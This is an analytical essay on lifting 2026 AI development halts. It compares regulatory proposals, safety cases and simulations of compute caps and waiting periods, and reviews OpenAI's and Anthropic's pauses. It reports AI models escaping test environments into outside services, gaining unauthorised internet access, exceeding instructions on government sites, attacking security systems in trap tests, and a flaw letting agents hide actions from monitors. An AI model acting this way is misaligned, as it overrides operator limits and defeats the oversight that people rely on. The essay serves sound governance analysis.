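Amodei's position changed between June and November 2026, and so did the order of reopening that his proposals imply. His June essay compared AI models to aircraft and proposed that qualified third parties test powerful models for risks in cybersecurity, biological weapons, loss of control and automated AI research. The government could block or reverse the release of a model that posed unacceptable risks. A companion framework from Anthropic (2026) would have developers publish their results and answer to an agency with authority to act on them.

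The June list of powers covers deployment, so if the government used them, a company could keep training stronger models while it fixed the blocked one. Similarly, an aircraft manufacturer may design and build an aircraft before it has permission to carry passengers. The comparison is weak where AI research is becoming automated, because a withheld model, unlike an aircraft in a hangar, could help design the next one.

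In November Amodei proposed to cover the earlier stages too. Lifland (2026) quotes the relevant passages in the AI Futures Project's response, *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*. Companies would have to complete a risk assessment covering alignment, monitoring and security each time they started training a new frontier model or deploying one internally. Government agencies or licensed organisations would also test the models. The government could block commercial releases, internal training and internal deployment that presented an unacceptable risk, under a defined administrative process meant to prevent arbitrary decisions.

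These principles don't fix an order, because each stage has its own assessment and the government can block one while allowing another. A government could therefore let withheld models be released first by blocking new training, which it could not have done under the June proposal. A company may still go ahead by default unless the government objects. That default matters a lot when evidence is scarce, because an agency that can't show that a training run is too risky may have to let it proceed.

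Lifland supports the power to block but expects disputes. The AI Futures Project thinks contested judgements are unavoidable given the current state of risk assessment, but prefers them to trusting companies to weigh the risks and benefits of their own activities. Its larger disagreement with Amodei is about how much time is needed. Amodei thinks careful choices can make the risks "very small" and calls a pause infeasible and undesirable. The AI Futures Project thinks getting the risk very low would take many years of slower development, which is longer than the American lead over China and so would probably require an international agreement.

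Under a separate principle, companies could not use a significantly more capable new model to improve future ones for a set period, perhaps 60 to 90 days at first. Like Anthropic's own 14-day experiment, this would let companies release a model to customers before using it to develop its successor.

The order could also differ between states. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, agrees with Amodei that federal law should mostly set a minimum that states can exceed. A state could then try to keep a stage closed even if Congress allowed it to reopen. Both also want companies to remain liable for harm caused by a lack of reasonable care, even when they have complied with safety laws. This would give a company a reason to be careful with a withheld model after the government had cleared it.

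### Proposals that limit training first

The proposals that most clearly favour releasing first come from people who want a broad slowdown. In August 2026 the AI Futures Project proposed four options for US regulation, to be introduced roughly in order. The first is the temporary stop described earlier, in which companies could not improve even their internal models but would keep serving customers. The group calls it a stopgap until there are measures that allow training to resume.

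Either of the next two options could provide those measures. One would require companies to use, for example, at least 70% of their computing power to serve outside customers and 25% for safety work whose code and outputs they publish, leaving only 5% for everything else, including training. The other is the nine-month delay before a company may use a model for AI research. The fourth option is a ceiling on risk, which outside assessors would enforce. Customers have access to AI models throughout this sequence, while companies resume training slowly and under limits.

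The first option restricts improvement but barely addresses whether a particular withheld model is safe to sell. If a company must use all its computing power to serve customers, it has a strong reason to offer them its best model, even one it had withheld because it was good at hacking. The option would need a separate rule for releases, such as the testing Amodei proposes.

Researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that has long warned about superintelligence, have proposed an international agreement that would limit the scale of training and ban some research while preserving access to current AI applications. In *Safety-case-based pacing is not the right way to pace right now* (2026), Westover of the AI Futures Project describes it as an international ban until there is a science of how to build powerful AI safely. The ban would thus have no fixed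 end date. Existing products could continue, but a withheld model is a borderline case because it already exists but nobody outside the company depends on it.

Plan A, the AI Futures Project's international plan, would control the pace of AI development as part of a larger set of policies. The group defines pacing as moderating when developers in a given area reach specified capability levels. Resumption under such a plan is a matter of degree, because governments would keep adjusting the permitted rate of development. The group thinks its domestic options are also promising for international use, with some changes. If Plan A used them, existing models would stay on sale while countries negotiated how much training to allow.

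Neither plan solves the problem of what to do if negotiations fail. The AI Futures Project would pause AI research and development as soon as possible and try hard for a deal. If China seemed determined to race regardless, the United States would then resume as slowly as it could without losing. Training would then restart in response to China, even if no release or safety study had supplied new evidence.

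### The dispute over safety cases

Some proposals would let a company restart once it had made a good enough argument that its model was safe. Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026), in *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, describe a safety case as an organised argument, able to withstand challenge, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) recommended that governments encourage companies to produce and share safety cases, and consider using them to check compliance with future rules.

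Westover argues against relying on audit requirements to control the pace of AI now. In the version Westover criticises, a company must convince outside auditors before it deploys a model, and if it fails, it must halt development until it has dealt with their concerns. Training can therefore continue until the company wants to deploy the model.

One objection is that this point comes too late. Suppose auditors could always tell whether deploying a model would cause direct harm. Westover thinks it would still be a mistake to rely on their judgment alone, because thieves could steal the company's methods, or the model itself, before any deployment. Waiting until the auditors say to stop is also risky, because stopping may take longer than expected even when the limit is known exactly. Other countries have little reason to believe a promise to stop later, whereas a company that stops now has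 shown that it is serious.

The other main objection, which Westover raises, is that nobody knows even in theory how to make a compelling case that a model capable enough to be dangerous is safe. Auditors would have to rely on judgements with no principled basis, under heavy pressure to let progress continue. They would probably approve dangerous models, and the companies would carry on as before with an official endorsement.

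Westover also notes that if only deployment and risky behaviour bring scrutiny, companies have a reason to deploy less and to avoid tests in which a model might do something alarming. The public would then know less about what the strongest models can do. This problem is specific to resuming training first, which already reduces what outsiders can see.

As a stopgap, Westover would restrict AI research directly, for example by banning the use of models less than six months old in that research, or by capping the computing power companies devote to it. These limits don't require anyone to judge whether a particular model is safe, and they leave companies free to sell their models.

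Part of the answer to Westover is to require the safety case earlier, as OpenAI's September proposal would by requiring documentation before a reinforcement learning run continues. This would partly meet the complaint that deployment is too late, but it would make the second problem worse, because the safety case would then cover a model that is still being trained. OpenAI describes safety cases as an aspiration and acknowledges that they are hard to make as rigorous for AI as for aviation or nuclear power, because complex new behaviour emerges at each level of capability.

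The AI Futures Project's own August proposals offer a better reply. They describe a limit on risk, such as a 1% chance of existential catastrophe per month, enforced by outside assessors, as the ideal system if governments can run it well. A cap on computing power treats careful and reckless companies alike, whereas under a limit on risk a company could gain by choosing a safer method even if it was ten times less efficient, and could advance when it had strong evidence of safety. The group listed this option last because it needs more preparation and is more vulnerable to incompetent or malicious officials.

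The disagreement is therefore mostly about timing. Westover, too, wants a science of risk assessment and thinks governments should eventually weigh risks as a whole. Westover's argument seems right for starting a halt, since a government can enforce a limit on computing power long before anyone knows how to write a good safety case. But a simple limit gives no basis for deciding when to end it. Somebody eventually has to judge that a new training run is safe enough, and that judgement will be some kind of safety case. Pressure from companies could corrupt it, as Westover fears, but could also lead to a higher cap or a shorter waiting period, though outsiders can more easily see when someone has weakened a numerical limit.

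### One company under three sets of rules

Suppose a company finished a model, A, four months ago and has not released it. A can automate cyberattacks on reasonably well-defended targets, which makes it High by OpenAI's standard. The company later began training a stronger model, B, and stopped when an early version seemed to be Critical. It expects to finish the safeguards for selling A in one month and those for training B in two.

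| Activity | OpenAI's Preparedness Framework | Amodei's November principles | AI Futures Project's first option for three months, then its third |
|---|---|---|---|
| Selling A | After one month | After outside testing, unless the government blocks it | Allowed immediately |
| Using A for AI research | Allowed; large-scale use needs safeguards against misalignment | After a risk assessment, unless the government blocks it | After five months |
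| Restarting B | After two months | After a risk assessment, unless the government blocks it | After three months |

Under OpenAI's framework, A goes on sale first only because its safeguards are ready first. If the company finished B's safeguards in two weeks, B's training would restart before A's release. The company could therefore decide the order by assigning more people to one set of safeguards than the other, without debating which order was safer.

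Under Amodei's principles, the government would decide. It would probably find A easier to judge, because A is finished and B exists only in an early version. But the principles require an assessment when a company *commences* training, and this company's lawyers could argue that resuming B doesn't count because its training commenced before the halt. A law based on the principles would need to count a restart as commencing training. The waiting period wouldn't delay research with A, since four months is already longer than 90 days.

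The AI Futures Project's rules would restrict internal use the most. If all computing power really had to go to outside customers during the first three months, staff would have none left to run A for their own work. When the third option replaced the first, B could restart, but A would be only seven months old and could not help with AI research for another two months. Customers would have been using A for five months by then, or four if the company had waited to finish its safeguards first.

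## What simulations say about delaying training and delaying internal use

How much time a halt gains depends on which activity it restricts. The most detailed estimates come from the AI Futures Project's model of AI progress, which researchers have used to compare delaying training, delaying internal use and cutting computing power for research. The economist Li Gan has built a different model to study who should give up computing power for safety research. Both models simulate companies slowing down from full speed rather than restarting after a stop.

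### How the AI Futures model works

The model tracks capability through "effective compute", which combines the computing power spent on training with the quality of the methods. If a new method gives the same performance for half the computation, effective compute doubles, as it would if the company had twice as many chips. The AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) traces this measure to an earlier forecast by Cotra. Later models by Davidson and the research group Epoch added the effect of AI automating AI research.

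The simulation runs in a loop:

1. Computing power and labour determine how many experiments a company can run. Labour includes AI models that write code.
2. The number of experiments, multiplied by "research taste" (skill at choosing which experiments to run), gives research effort.
3. Research effort improves software efficiency, the performance a company gets from each unit of computation.
4. Better software and more training raise effective compute, and so capability.
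5. More capable models write more of the code and have better taste, which increases research effort.

AI models replace the researchers they outperform. At first they replace only the weakest researchers, so average taste rises slowly, then faster later.

Whether the loop speeds up depends on how quickly good ideas run out. If S is software efficiency and R is research effort, S grows at the relative rate

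R / S^β,

where β measures how much harder each further improvement is. Suppose β is 0.5. After software efficiency doubles, the company needs about 41% more research effort just to keep growing at the same rate. If the better models supply more than that, progress accelerates.

The project uses two milestones. The first, a Superhuman AI Researcher, matches the best humans at AI research and fully automates it. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) describe it as roughly the point at which a company would rather have only AI researchers than the world's best human team with no AI. They all expect this milestone in 2027 unless somebody deliberately slows development. The later one, a Top-Expert-Dominating AI, can automate nearly all white-collar work. The project calls the rapid progress around these milestones takeoff, or the intelligence explosion.

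### Caps, lags and freezes

*Comparing AI R&D compute caps and deployment lags*, a forum post by two of the project's researchers (elifland and romeo, 2026), compares two kinds of policy for slowing this loop. A research compute cap acts on the loop's first step, and a lag acts on its last. Under a lag of X months, a company may do AI research only with models that are at least X months old, or no more capable than those it had trained X months ago. A freeze bars any model above a fixed level of capability from AI research. A lag therefore lets the research assistant keep improving, though always some way behind the newest model, while a freeze holds it at the same level.

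A lag can delay internal use alone, or it can delay both internal use and release, which elifland and romeo call a "uniform" lag. An internal-only lag, like Amodei's waiting period, lets release come first, but a rival developer could then buy access to the new model and use it for AI research during the wait. A uniform lag prevents this because nobody may use the new model until the lag ends. Training continues in the meantime, so a uniform lag amounts to resuming training first with a temporary bar on internal use.

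Overall, elifland and romeo think caps are about as good as lags and freezes, or slightly better, though they say they may well change their minds. Ignoring politics, they would combine these measures, because a cap slows research immediately and a lag has longer-term structural benefits. One such benefit, according to the AI Futures Project's August proposals, is that a lag postpones the point at which a model doing AI research could sabotage that research or align its successor to itself instead of to its developers.

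*Delaying Internal Deployments Until After X Days of Safety Testing* (annawang, 2026) gives the most concrete design for a waiting period. The company sends an auditor a hash, a short fingerprint of a model's exact weights, and may then use that version only for safety testing until X days have passed. X would start at 10 and might rise to 90. Sending the hash marks the start of the wait, since internal use otherwise has no identifiable starting moment. In an emergency, the auditor could allow early use of a named version, for instance to counter a model that was already causing damage.

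This design deliberately lets training continue during the wait. If the wait also blocked training, annawang argues, developers would submit fewer versions for testing, and improved methods would pile up unused until training resumed, which is a small-scale version of the overhang problem.

Caps and lags both need inspectors who can see what a company's chips are doing. In *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool* (2026), Lifland points out that a company could evade a delay on internal use by running the banned model on unmonitored chips. Counting only the computing power labelled as research wouldn't reveal this.

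### How long each measure delays powerful AI

Lifland's response to Amodei's November essay gives median estimates for three measures, and *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Larsen and Dean, 2026) gives a rough estimate for a cap.

| Measure | Estimated delay |
|---|---|
| Six-week delay to a pretraining run, with research continuing | 2 to 3 days to dangerous capabilities |
| 14-day waiting period throughout takeoff | About 2 weeks to a Superhuman AI Researcher and 4 weeks to a Top-Expert-Dominating AI |
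| 60- to 90-day waiting period | About 2 months and 3.5 to 5 months, respectively |
| 15% research compute cap from January 2027 | About a year to the intelligence explosion |

These numbers are very uncertain. Lifland describes the distributions behind the waiting-period medians as wide. The figures for 60 to 90 days are based on an assumption Lifland calls generous, that the rule starts in January 2027 and covers every incremental improvement to a model. If companies could exempt small upgrades, the delay would shrink. Lifland also thinks the pretraining estimate is slightly too low, but even if the true figure were five times higher, a six-week delay would gain only about two weeks.

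The pretraining delay probably achieves so little because researchers keep testing ideas with the models they already have, so the training run uses better methods when it starts.

Gould and Bostock (2026) reached similar results with the same simulation model in a separate study of waiting periods, *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*. They found that a 14-day wait delays superintelligence by 37 days. Amodei had argued for pacing on the grounds that an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk, but Gould and Bostock conclude that a 60-day wait would delay superintelligence by far less than that. They say the delay is short because research continues with the best AI model already in use, which is only slightly behind the new one.

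It may seem odd that the delay is nevertheless longer than the wait. The reason is that each generation of models helps to build the next, so the handicap repeats. A stripped-down version of the loop makes this clear. Let A be the factor by which AI help multiplies the speed of research, and suppose A itself grows in proportion to that speed. Without a waiting period, A grows exponentially at some rate g. With a waiting period of length L, growth at any moment depends on what A was L months earlier, so A settles into a slower rate r, where

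r = g × e^(−rL).

For A to grow N-fold takes ln N / g without the wait and ln N / r with it. When L is short, 1/r exceeds 1/g by about L, so the delay is roughly

L × ln N.

For example, suppose that research speed doubles every six months at first and that AI help eventually multiplies it tenfold. The tenfold increase takes 19.9 months without a waiting period and 24.1 months with a two-month wait, a delay of 4.2 months (the shortcut gives 4.6). The full model is much more complex, but its results follow the same pattern, with the later milestone delayed more than the earlier one.

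A compute cap is a much larger intervention. In Larsen and Dean's illustrative company, capability research takes 64% of computing power, and another 2% serves customers whose data the company then trains on. A 15% cap would cut that total of 66% by more than three quarters. One way to gauge the effect is a formula that Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, takes from Ryan Greenblatt, in which software progress is proportional to

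labour^0.55 × research computing power^0.45.

With labour unchanged, the cap would immediately reduce progress to about 51% of its former pace. A waiting period would have to remove about 70% of all research labour, human and AI together, to slow progress as much. Making researchers use a model that is two weeks or even three months old is very unlikely to remove that much labour.

But the cap is also harder to enforce than it looks from those numbers. Larsen and Dean count any work that improves capabilities as capability research, even if it also improves safety, and concede that they can't define the boundary precisely. In the full version of the proposal, Dean and Larsen (2026) argue that strong auditing could limit the error to about 6%, even if companies tried to cheat. If that means 6 percentage points of all computing power, a company that reported 15% might really be using 21%.

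Larsen and Dean don't think a year is enough, either. They want governments to use it to set up a more durable policy.

### Gan's model of who should pay for safety research

Caps and lags slow capability work. Gan asks whether computing power for safety research should come from customers or from capability research. The answer bears on which restriction to lift first, because taking it from capability research resembles keeping a training limit while sales continue, and taking it from customers resembles letting training run while restricting sales. The match is only rough, because customers in the model always have access to the newest AI and only the amount of service changes.

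In *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, Gan (2026) imagines a company that puts 50% of its computing power into capability research, 5% into safety research and 45% into serving customers. With this split, the company advances from AI that automates coding to a Top-Expert-Dominating AI in 18 months. Its total computing power doubles every six months. Capability grows in proportion to the square root of the computing power used for capability research, multiplied by a factor for AI's help, which rises tenfold over the period.

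As in Gan's earlier model, safety research builds up a stock of knowledge, here called K. The chance of catastrophe in each month, given that none has happened yet, is

(state hazard + step hazard × speed of progress) × e^(−K).

The sum of these monthly hazards over the whole period is H. The probability of a catastrophe, defined here as a permanent loss of human control over AI, is 1 − e^(−H). At full speed, H is about 1.39, so the probability is 75%.

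The 75% risk is an input that Gan takes from an example by the AI Futures Project. The project also judged that the risk could fall to 40%, which Gan interprets as the effect of a 12-month pause at the start. Gan sets the productivity of safety research in the model to match these figures. The results therefore follow from the project's beliefs about risk and give no independent support for them.

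A regulator then chooses how to divide the computing power. Over the 18 months, it may cut the services customers would otherwise have received by at most 11.5%, and it may not delay any level of capability by more than a year. If customers give up a constant share, safety research can rise to 14.8% of computing power, and the probability of catastrophe falls to about 58%. The regulator does better by concentrating safety work at the beginning, when there is less computing power to take from customers and nearly all the danger is still ahead. In Gan's best schedule of this kind, safety research starts with more than a third of all computing power and returns to 5% halfway through the rise in capability. The probability of catastrophe then falls to 51% without delaying capability.

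That lowers H from 1.39 to 0.71, or by nearly half. Gan also ran the model with a full-speed risk of 25%, and the same kind of schedule reduced that risk to 14%, the same proportional cut in H.

Whether safety research should take computing power only from customers or also from capability research depends on how much research computing can serve customers once the frontier work is finished. The more that can, the more customers lose when that work is delayed. The break-even point comes when customers end up with 63.5% of computing power. Above that share, safety research should take computing power only from customers, and below it, capability research should give up some too.

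At the constant-share optimum, taking a unit of computing power from capability research reduces hazard by 25% more than taking it from customers, because progress slows and safety knowledge has longer to build up. But slower progress also delays the moment when customers get the freed computers. In the model, the value of service rises with the square root of customers' share of computing power, so raising that share from 35.2% to 95% makes their service 64% more valuable, while raising it to 45% adds only 13%. Slowing research is better when the gain is below 34%, which puts the threshold at a final share of 63.5%.

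Several plausible changes to the assumptions reverse the answer. If capability research uses more than 64% of computing power at the start, the computing power for safety research should come from capability research whatever happens afterwards, because a small cut then causes little delay. Gan notes that, according to Anthropic's accounts for the first half of 2026, at least 73% of its spending on computing power went to uses other than serving paying customers. On that figure, safety research should draw on capability research's share, although the 73% also includes free users and safety work. The answer also reverses if the regulator may take more than about 30% of customers' services, because there would by then be little left to take from them.

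These simulations don't measure how dangerous it is to release a model. State hazard in Gan's equation depends on how capable the model is but not on how many people use it, so doubling the number of customers adds no risk in the simulation. Half of the baseline safety learning needs no dedicated computing power, and Gan gives studying deployed models as an example, but this learning continues at the same pace however much service customers receive. The simulation therefore leaves out both the main risk and the main benefit of releasing withheld models first.

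### If AI speeds up AI research less than expected

A waiting period works only by making researchers use weaker AI, so it gains little if AI does little to speed up research. In the stripped-down loop, a two-month wait gains nothing if AI never speeds up research, 2 months if AI eventually makes research three times as fast, 4.2 months if ten times as fast, and 6.2 months if thirty times as fast.

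Estimates of how much AI speeds up research today differ. METR estimated that Anthropic is progressing about twice as fast as it did historically, with anything from 1.3 to 3 times plausible, and attributed perhaps 80% of the acceleration to AI. Tadepalli argues that AI's share is below half after accounting for the extra research computing power that Anthropic would have added to make use of its more productive researchers. If that is correct, it favours caps over waiting periods, because more of the acceleration would come from computing power, which a cap restricts directly.

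*Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (2025) goes further and leaves out AI's help with research altogether. It measures capability by time horizon, the length of the tasks that AI can complete, and treats computing power for experiments as the only input to better methods. In that model, halving the growth of computing power halves the growth of time horizons. A waiting period before internal use would not change the pace, because the model assumes that researchers get no help from AI.

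The delay from a cap depends much less on this assumption because, in Gan's equations, a company with less computing power for research still passes through the same levels of capability and gets the same AI help at each, only later. If the full-speed period is fixed at 18 months, the strength of that help doesn't affect the delay, and halving the research share always delays the end by 4.1 months. Applying the same equations to a cut from 66% to 15%, the size of Larsen and Dean's cap, gives a delay of about 9 months. This is reasonably close to their estimate of a year, given how different the models are.

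AI help still matters indirectly because it may shorten the full-speed period. If that period lasted 9 months instead of 18, the same cut would gain only about 6 months.

Gan's answer on funding is also fairly robust. The threshold rises from 63.5% to 78.6% if AI makes research 3 times as fast by the end of the period, and falls to 53.9% if AI makes it 30 times as fast. Both thresholds are still between 45% and 95%, the shares of computing power that customers end up with in Gan's two main cases.

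The effect of a waiting period also depends on when AI starts to contribute heavily to AI research. METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026) describes a deliberately conservative version of the AI Futures model. Its median date for automating more than 99% of AI research is late 2032, and most of its simulations still show AI becoming at least a thousand times as efficient by 2035. Under these assumptions, a waiting period introduced in 2027 would do little at first and more later. METR's more recent estimate of the acceleration at Anthropic suggests that faster versions of the model deserve more weight now than they did in February 2026, when the forecast was made.

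### From slowing down to restarting

The clearest lesson for lifting a halt is that stopping only pretraining gains very little time if researchers carry on with their experiments, so allowing pretraining to resume gives up very little. Someone who wants to release withheld models first to gain time for safety work therefore needs a training limit that also restricts research. A cap on research computing power would do this. In Larsen and Dean's example, capping capability research at 20% of computing power also raises the share serving customers from 19% to 51%.

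The simulated delays don't measure how much time a company would lose by reopening each activity, because the simulations keep each measure in place and so leave out the overhang that a company could exploit once the limit ended. In *How should you slow down AI progress if it becomes necessary?*, felipecalerof argues, similarly to AI Impacts, that an early pause may leave less time later, when safety work matters most, and therefore prefers limits that governments can adjust, such as a variable-rate tax.

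Waiting periods have a further problem after a halt, because time under the halt counts towards the wait. A model that a company finished just before a six-month halt would already be more than 90 days old when the halt ended. The company could use it for AI research immediately, and the rule would delay only later models. The waiting period would need to start some time after the model was finished to affect the first step out of a halt.

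Patel (2026), in *Anthropic & OpenAI should release their secret internal models*, proposes a rule that would have this effect, though as an amendment to Amodei's waiting period. A company could not use a model to build its successor until the public had used that model for at least 90 days. Brinton, in *If it's not safe for the public*, suggests a simpler rule with no fixed wait, under which companies could use only released models for internal research. Brinton doesn't think this would slow AI enough by itself.

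Either rule would have to specify what counts as the same model. A company might release a restricted version, as Anthropic did with Fable 5, while its researchers used one with the safeguards removed. Ninety days of public use would then reveal less about the version the researchers used. Patel's rule would also give a company a new reason to release a model it considered too dangerous to sell, since otherwise its researchers could never use it to build the next one.

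## How the halts of 2026 were lifted

In the second half of 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic each voluntarily halted parts of their work twice. By early December, three of the four halts had mostly ended. Neither company is known to have adopted a policy of releasing withheld models before resuming training. OpenAI came closest to choosing between the two orders in late August, when it restarted a large training run about a week before it released Astra.

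### OpenAI's summer halt

OpenAI had two reasons to stop. In July, its models broke out of a test environment and into Hugging Face's systems. *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (Forlini, 2026) adds that they also broke into four other services, which OpenAI did not name. The second reason was Astra, which had no part in the break-in. According to OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), tests of Astra in early August showed such progress that the company could no longer rule out a Critical cybersecurity rating.

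OpenAI's earliest stop came immediately after the Hugging Face break-in, before the company had the Astra results, so the halt began as a reaction to the break-in. OpenAI told reporters that its new safeguards were not a direct reaction to it, which may be true.

The halt had several layers, which OpenAI lifted at different times:

- Immediately after the break-in, OpenAI stopped running frontier models in its research clusters wherever a model could execute code or use tools that could reach the internet. It restored a more limited way to execute code "fairly quickly". Staff then reviewed the affected workloads (individual jobs such as a test or a training run) one by one, let some resume and required changes to others.
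- For two weeks, OpenAI stopped reinforcement learning on its latest models intended for deployment, including some of Astra's training. It then continued with smaller runs under stricter controls.
- On August 7, it paused any internal work with Astra that fell short of new security requirements. Much of this work was still waiting on August 18, and OpenAI was moving safety and alignment work to the new environments first.
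- It held back its largest planned reinforcement learning run for longer. OpenAI restarted the large run on August 28, while some smaller experimental runs stayed on hold.

Forlini reports that OpenAI had never before paused parts of AI development over safety concerns. OpenAI cleared internal use to resume one workload at a time, although rules tend to treat internal use as a single activity. This got around a problem raised by Kwon and Casper, who had doubted that internal use always has an identifiable starting point. It also let OpenAI bring back safety research before other work. But outsiders can't check such a process without a list of the workloads, and OpenAI's only public measure of what was still waiting on August 18 was "a significant number".

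The new monitoring system can also trigger a small halt. When it raises a highest-priority alert, the safety, security and research teams have 30 minutes to establish that it is a false alarm. If they can't, they are expected to pause the activity. The bar for stopping is much lower than if the company's leadership had to decide, and the burden of proof is on those who want to continue.

OpenAI's standard for restarting the large run is less clear. On August 18, OpenAI said it was using smaller runs to assess how models behaved, check its safeguards and collect more evidence of alignment before going ahead. It restarted the large run ten days later. On September 1, it said it had first put new safety and security requirements in place, but it did not specify what result would have kept the run on hold.

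OpenAI did publish some evidence of alignment that day. It had turned the hardest tasks from the evaluation in which the break-in happened into a trap, to see whether a model would attack nearby security systems instead of solving its task. GPT-5.6 Sol, an earlier model running without its usual safeguards, tried to do so in 56% of the tests, and Astra never did. This is a large improvement, though a model may recognise that it is being tested. However, OpenAI had tested the version of Astra it was about to sell, and the large training run was for future versions. The company therefore had to assume that good behaviour would survive a lot more reinforcement learning, which can teach a model to cheat.

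In its three posts from August 7 to September 1, OpenAI did not make the restart depend on anyone outside the company. It planned to have government agencies and selected safety organisations test Astra, but it did not describe their approval as a condition for more training. The final decision belonged to OpenAI's leadership, as the company's framework provides.

OpenAI announced on September 1 that Astra's safeguards were good enough for release, and Fortune (2026) reported on September 8 that the rollout had started a few days earlier. Training therefore resumed first, but the gap was so short that the case provides almost no evidence about whether that order is better. OpenAI could not have learned much from a week of the restarted run before releasing Astra, and it had no customer feedback on the model before the run began. The company was preparing both steps at once and took each when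 its safeguards seemed ready, as one would expect from its framework.

### OpenAI's September halt

OpenAI stopped again about three weeks after the large run restarted. On September 20, an internal research model briefly gained limited internet access that it was not supposed to have. OpenAI halted training and evaluation of its most capable models, according to a Reuters report in KSL's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training with enhanced security, no internet access*. (The report dates the incident to September 2, apparently a misprint.) The company must also have stopped at least some internal use, because it resumed internal use on October 1 along with reinforcement learning.

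The public first heard a different explanation for the halt. On September 25, OpenAI disclosed that it was reviewing several incidents from the summer in which its agents had gone beyond their instructions while searching US government websites. *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites* (Condon, 2026) reported that the company decided to halt hours later. Both accounts could be partly right, since the government incidents may have influenced when OpenAI announced the halt. But someone who read only the September coverage would have misunderstood what the company needed to fix before restarting.

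OpenAI promised to resume "only when we are confident that we have additional safeguards," and said it expected to have to pause again as AI developed. The condition was OpenAI's own confidence, so nobody else could tell whether the company had met it.

OpenAI barred internet access during the training of frontier models and had teams of AI agents try to break out of their restricted environments. Reuters' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) says the agents found previously unknown flaws, which OpenAI fixed. One was in Brotli, a data compression tool that many other organisations use, so the exercise also helped people outside the company.

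An attempted break-out is a better test of containment than a list of new controls, because it can reveal that the containment doesn't work. A halt of this kind needs an early exception for such tests, since a company can't find out whether its environments will hold a capable model without running capable models in them. This was one of the activities that OpenAI had suspended.

OpenAI then resumed training and internal use on the same day. This makes some sense, because during reinforcement learning a model runs code and uses tools much as it does when it works for staff, and the same controls can cover both. But OpenAI could have allowed internal use first and watched for a few weeks to see whether the new controls worked before it started making the models stronger. This would have tested the controls at lower risk if internal use is less dangerous than training, though internal use may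 be just as dangerous when a model is already very good at hacking.

Three days before the restart, OpenAI had proposed requiring safety documentation for such runs. However, the reported conditions for October 1 were all security measures. The restart may have come close to OpenAI's proposed standard, but no public document would let anyone check.

Outside checks also came late. OpenAI disclosed the restart on October 23, about three weeks after it happened. The day before, METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety group, had reported several new vulnerabilities that they had found in OpenAI's internal systems during a pilot review earlier in the year. One could have let agents keep hundreds of their actions from being monitored. OpenAI told them that it had patched every vulnerability affecting its production safeguards, but METR and Redwood had not verified the fixes, so at the time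 of the restart the public had only OpenAI's own account of the state of its defences.

The second halt seems to show that the August conditions were too weak in some respects, but also that the system partly worked. About three weeks after OpenAI had judged its new requirements good enough for a very large run, a model got past its restrictions and reached the internet. The incident was brief, however, and OpenAI contained it and stopped. The consequences were far smaller than in July.

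Under the expected-loss test, the September incident also favors resuming training first, provided that the company watches its models closely and stops when something goes wrong. The warning came from a research model inside the company, not from the many customers who had started using Astra, so the flaw was found with little loss.

Much of the other evidence came from old records. OpenAI has been reviewing what its models did since the Hugging Face break-in, and by late October it had told more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity by its agents. Learning this required neither a release nor a new training run. OpenAI restarted its large run in August, well before this review was over, so it did not yet know everything its existing models had done. Finishing such a review would be a sensible condition for ending a halt, whether release or training comes first.

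### Anthropic's paused training and its later delay

Anthropic paused some of its work after three incidents in which its models took unauthorised actions during cybersecurity tests. It disclosed the incidents in July. Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* describes the pauses, based on a company post from September 1. Anthropic stopped outside cybersecurity evaluations of its unreleased models and briefly stopped its own tests of them. For several weeks it also stopped using those models' higher-risk reinforcement learning environments, which are sets of tasks and tools that a model practises with.

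By September 1, most reinforcement learning had resumed. Some high-risk environments stayed closed until staff had reviewed them by hand or updated the monitoring tools. Anthropic said it had wanted time to introduce real-time monitoring and better isolate its environments.

Like OpenAI, Anthropic therefore reopened training piece by piece, starting with what it considered less dangerous. This assumes the company can tell which environments are dangerous. OpenAI's experience is a reason for caution, because before the break-in it had concentrated its monitoring on the work it considered riskiest, which left out some of the runs in which models used tools. It has since had to widen the coverage.

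Anthropic also required each reassigned team to meet certain security criteria before returning to its old work. It had moved around 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy work, and pretraining researchers to safeguards and security. Product teams stopped developing new features in the meantime. The requirement gives people who want to return to capability work or new products a reason to finish the security work first. It could also tempt them to declare that work finished too early, so it matters who checks the criteria.

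Most of the training restarted before METR's planned independent review. Anthropic had previously argued that advancing capabilities would not immediately require it to pause as long as it followed its safety guardrails. The summer's pauses followed incidents in tests, not a new capability rating, so they don't quite contradict this. But they suggest that a framework built around capability levels will miss some occasions when a company needs to stop.

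*Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes Amodei as saying that no incident, or credible concern about one, prompted the second Anthropic halt. He explains that the company had decided to require a higher standard of alignment and security for its next generation of models than it had at the time. It therefore delayed pretraining by at least six weeks, from November to January.

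Security is a good reason to delay pretraining in particular, because work to prevent the theft of a model's weights does the most good before a training run produces them. The delay probably does less for alignment, unless Anthropic uses the time well. *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* (Rojas, 2026) reports that the company is moving more than 100 technical employees from reinforcement learning, pretraining and inference (running trained models) to safety-related projects. Their reassignment may matter more than the six-week delay itself, which Lifland estimates will postpone dangerous capabilities by only two or three days.

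This halt hasn't ended yet. The announcement sets both a condition and a date, and the condition might not be met by that date. If the security work is incomplete in January, "at least six weeks" allows a longer delay. If Anthropic starts on time, outsiders will need to know what security standard it reached, because the date alone won't show whether the condition had any effect.

### The four cases compared

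| | OpenAI, July to August | OpenAI, September 20 to October 1 | Anthropic, summer | Anthropic, from November |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trigger | Hugging Face break-in; possible Critical rating for Astra | Research model gained internet access | Three incidents in cybersecurity tests | No incident; the company wanted a higher standard |
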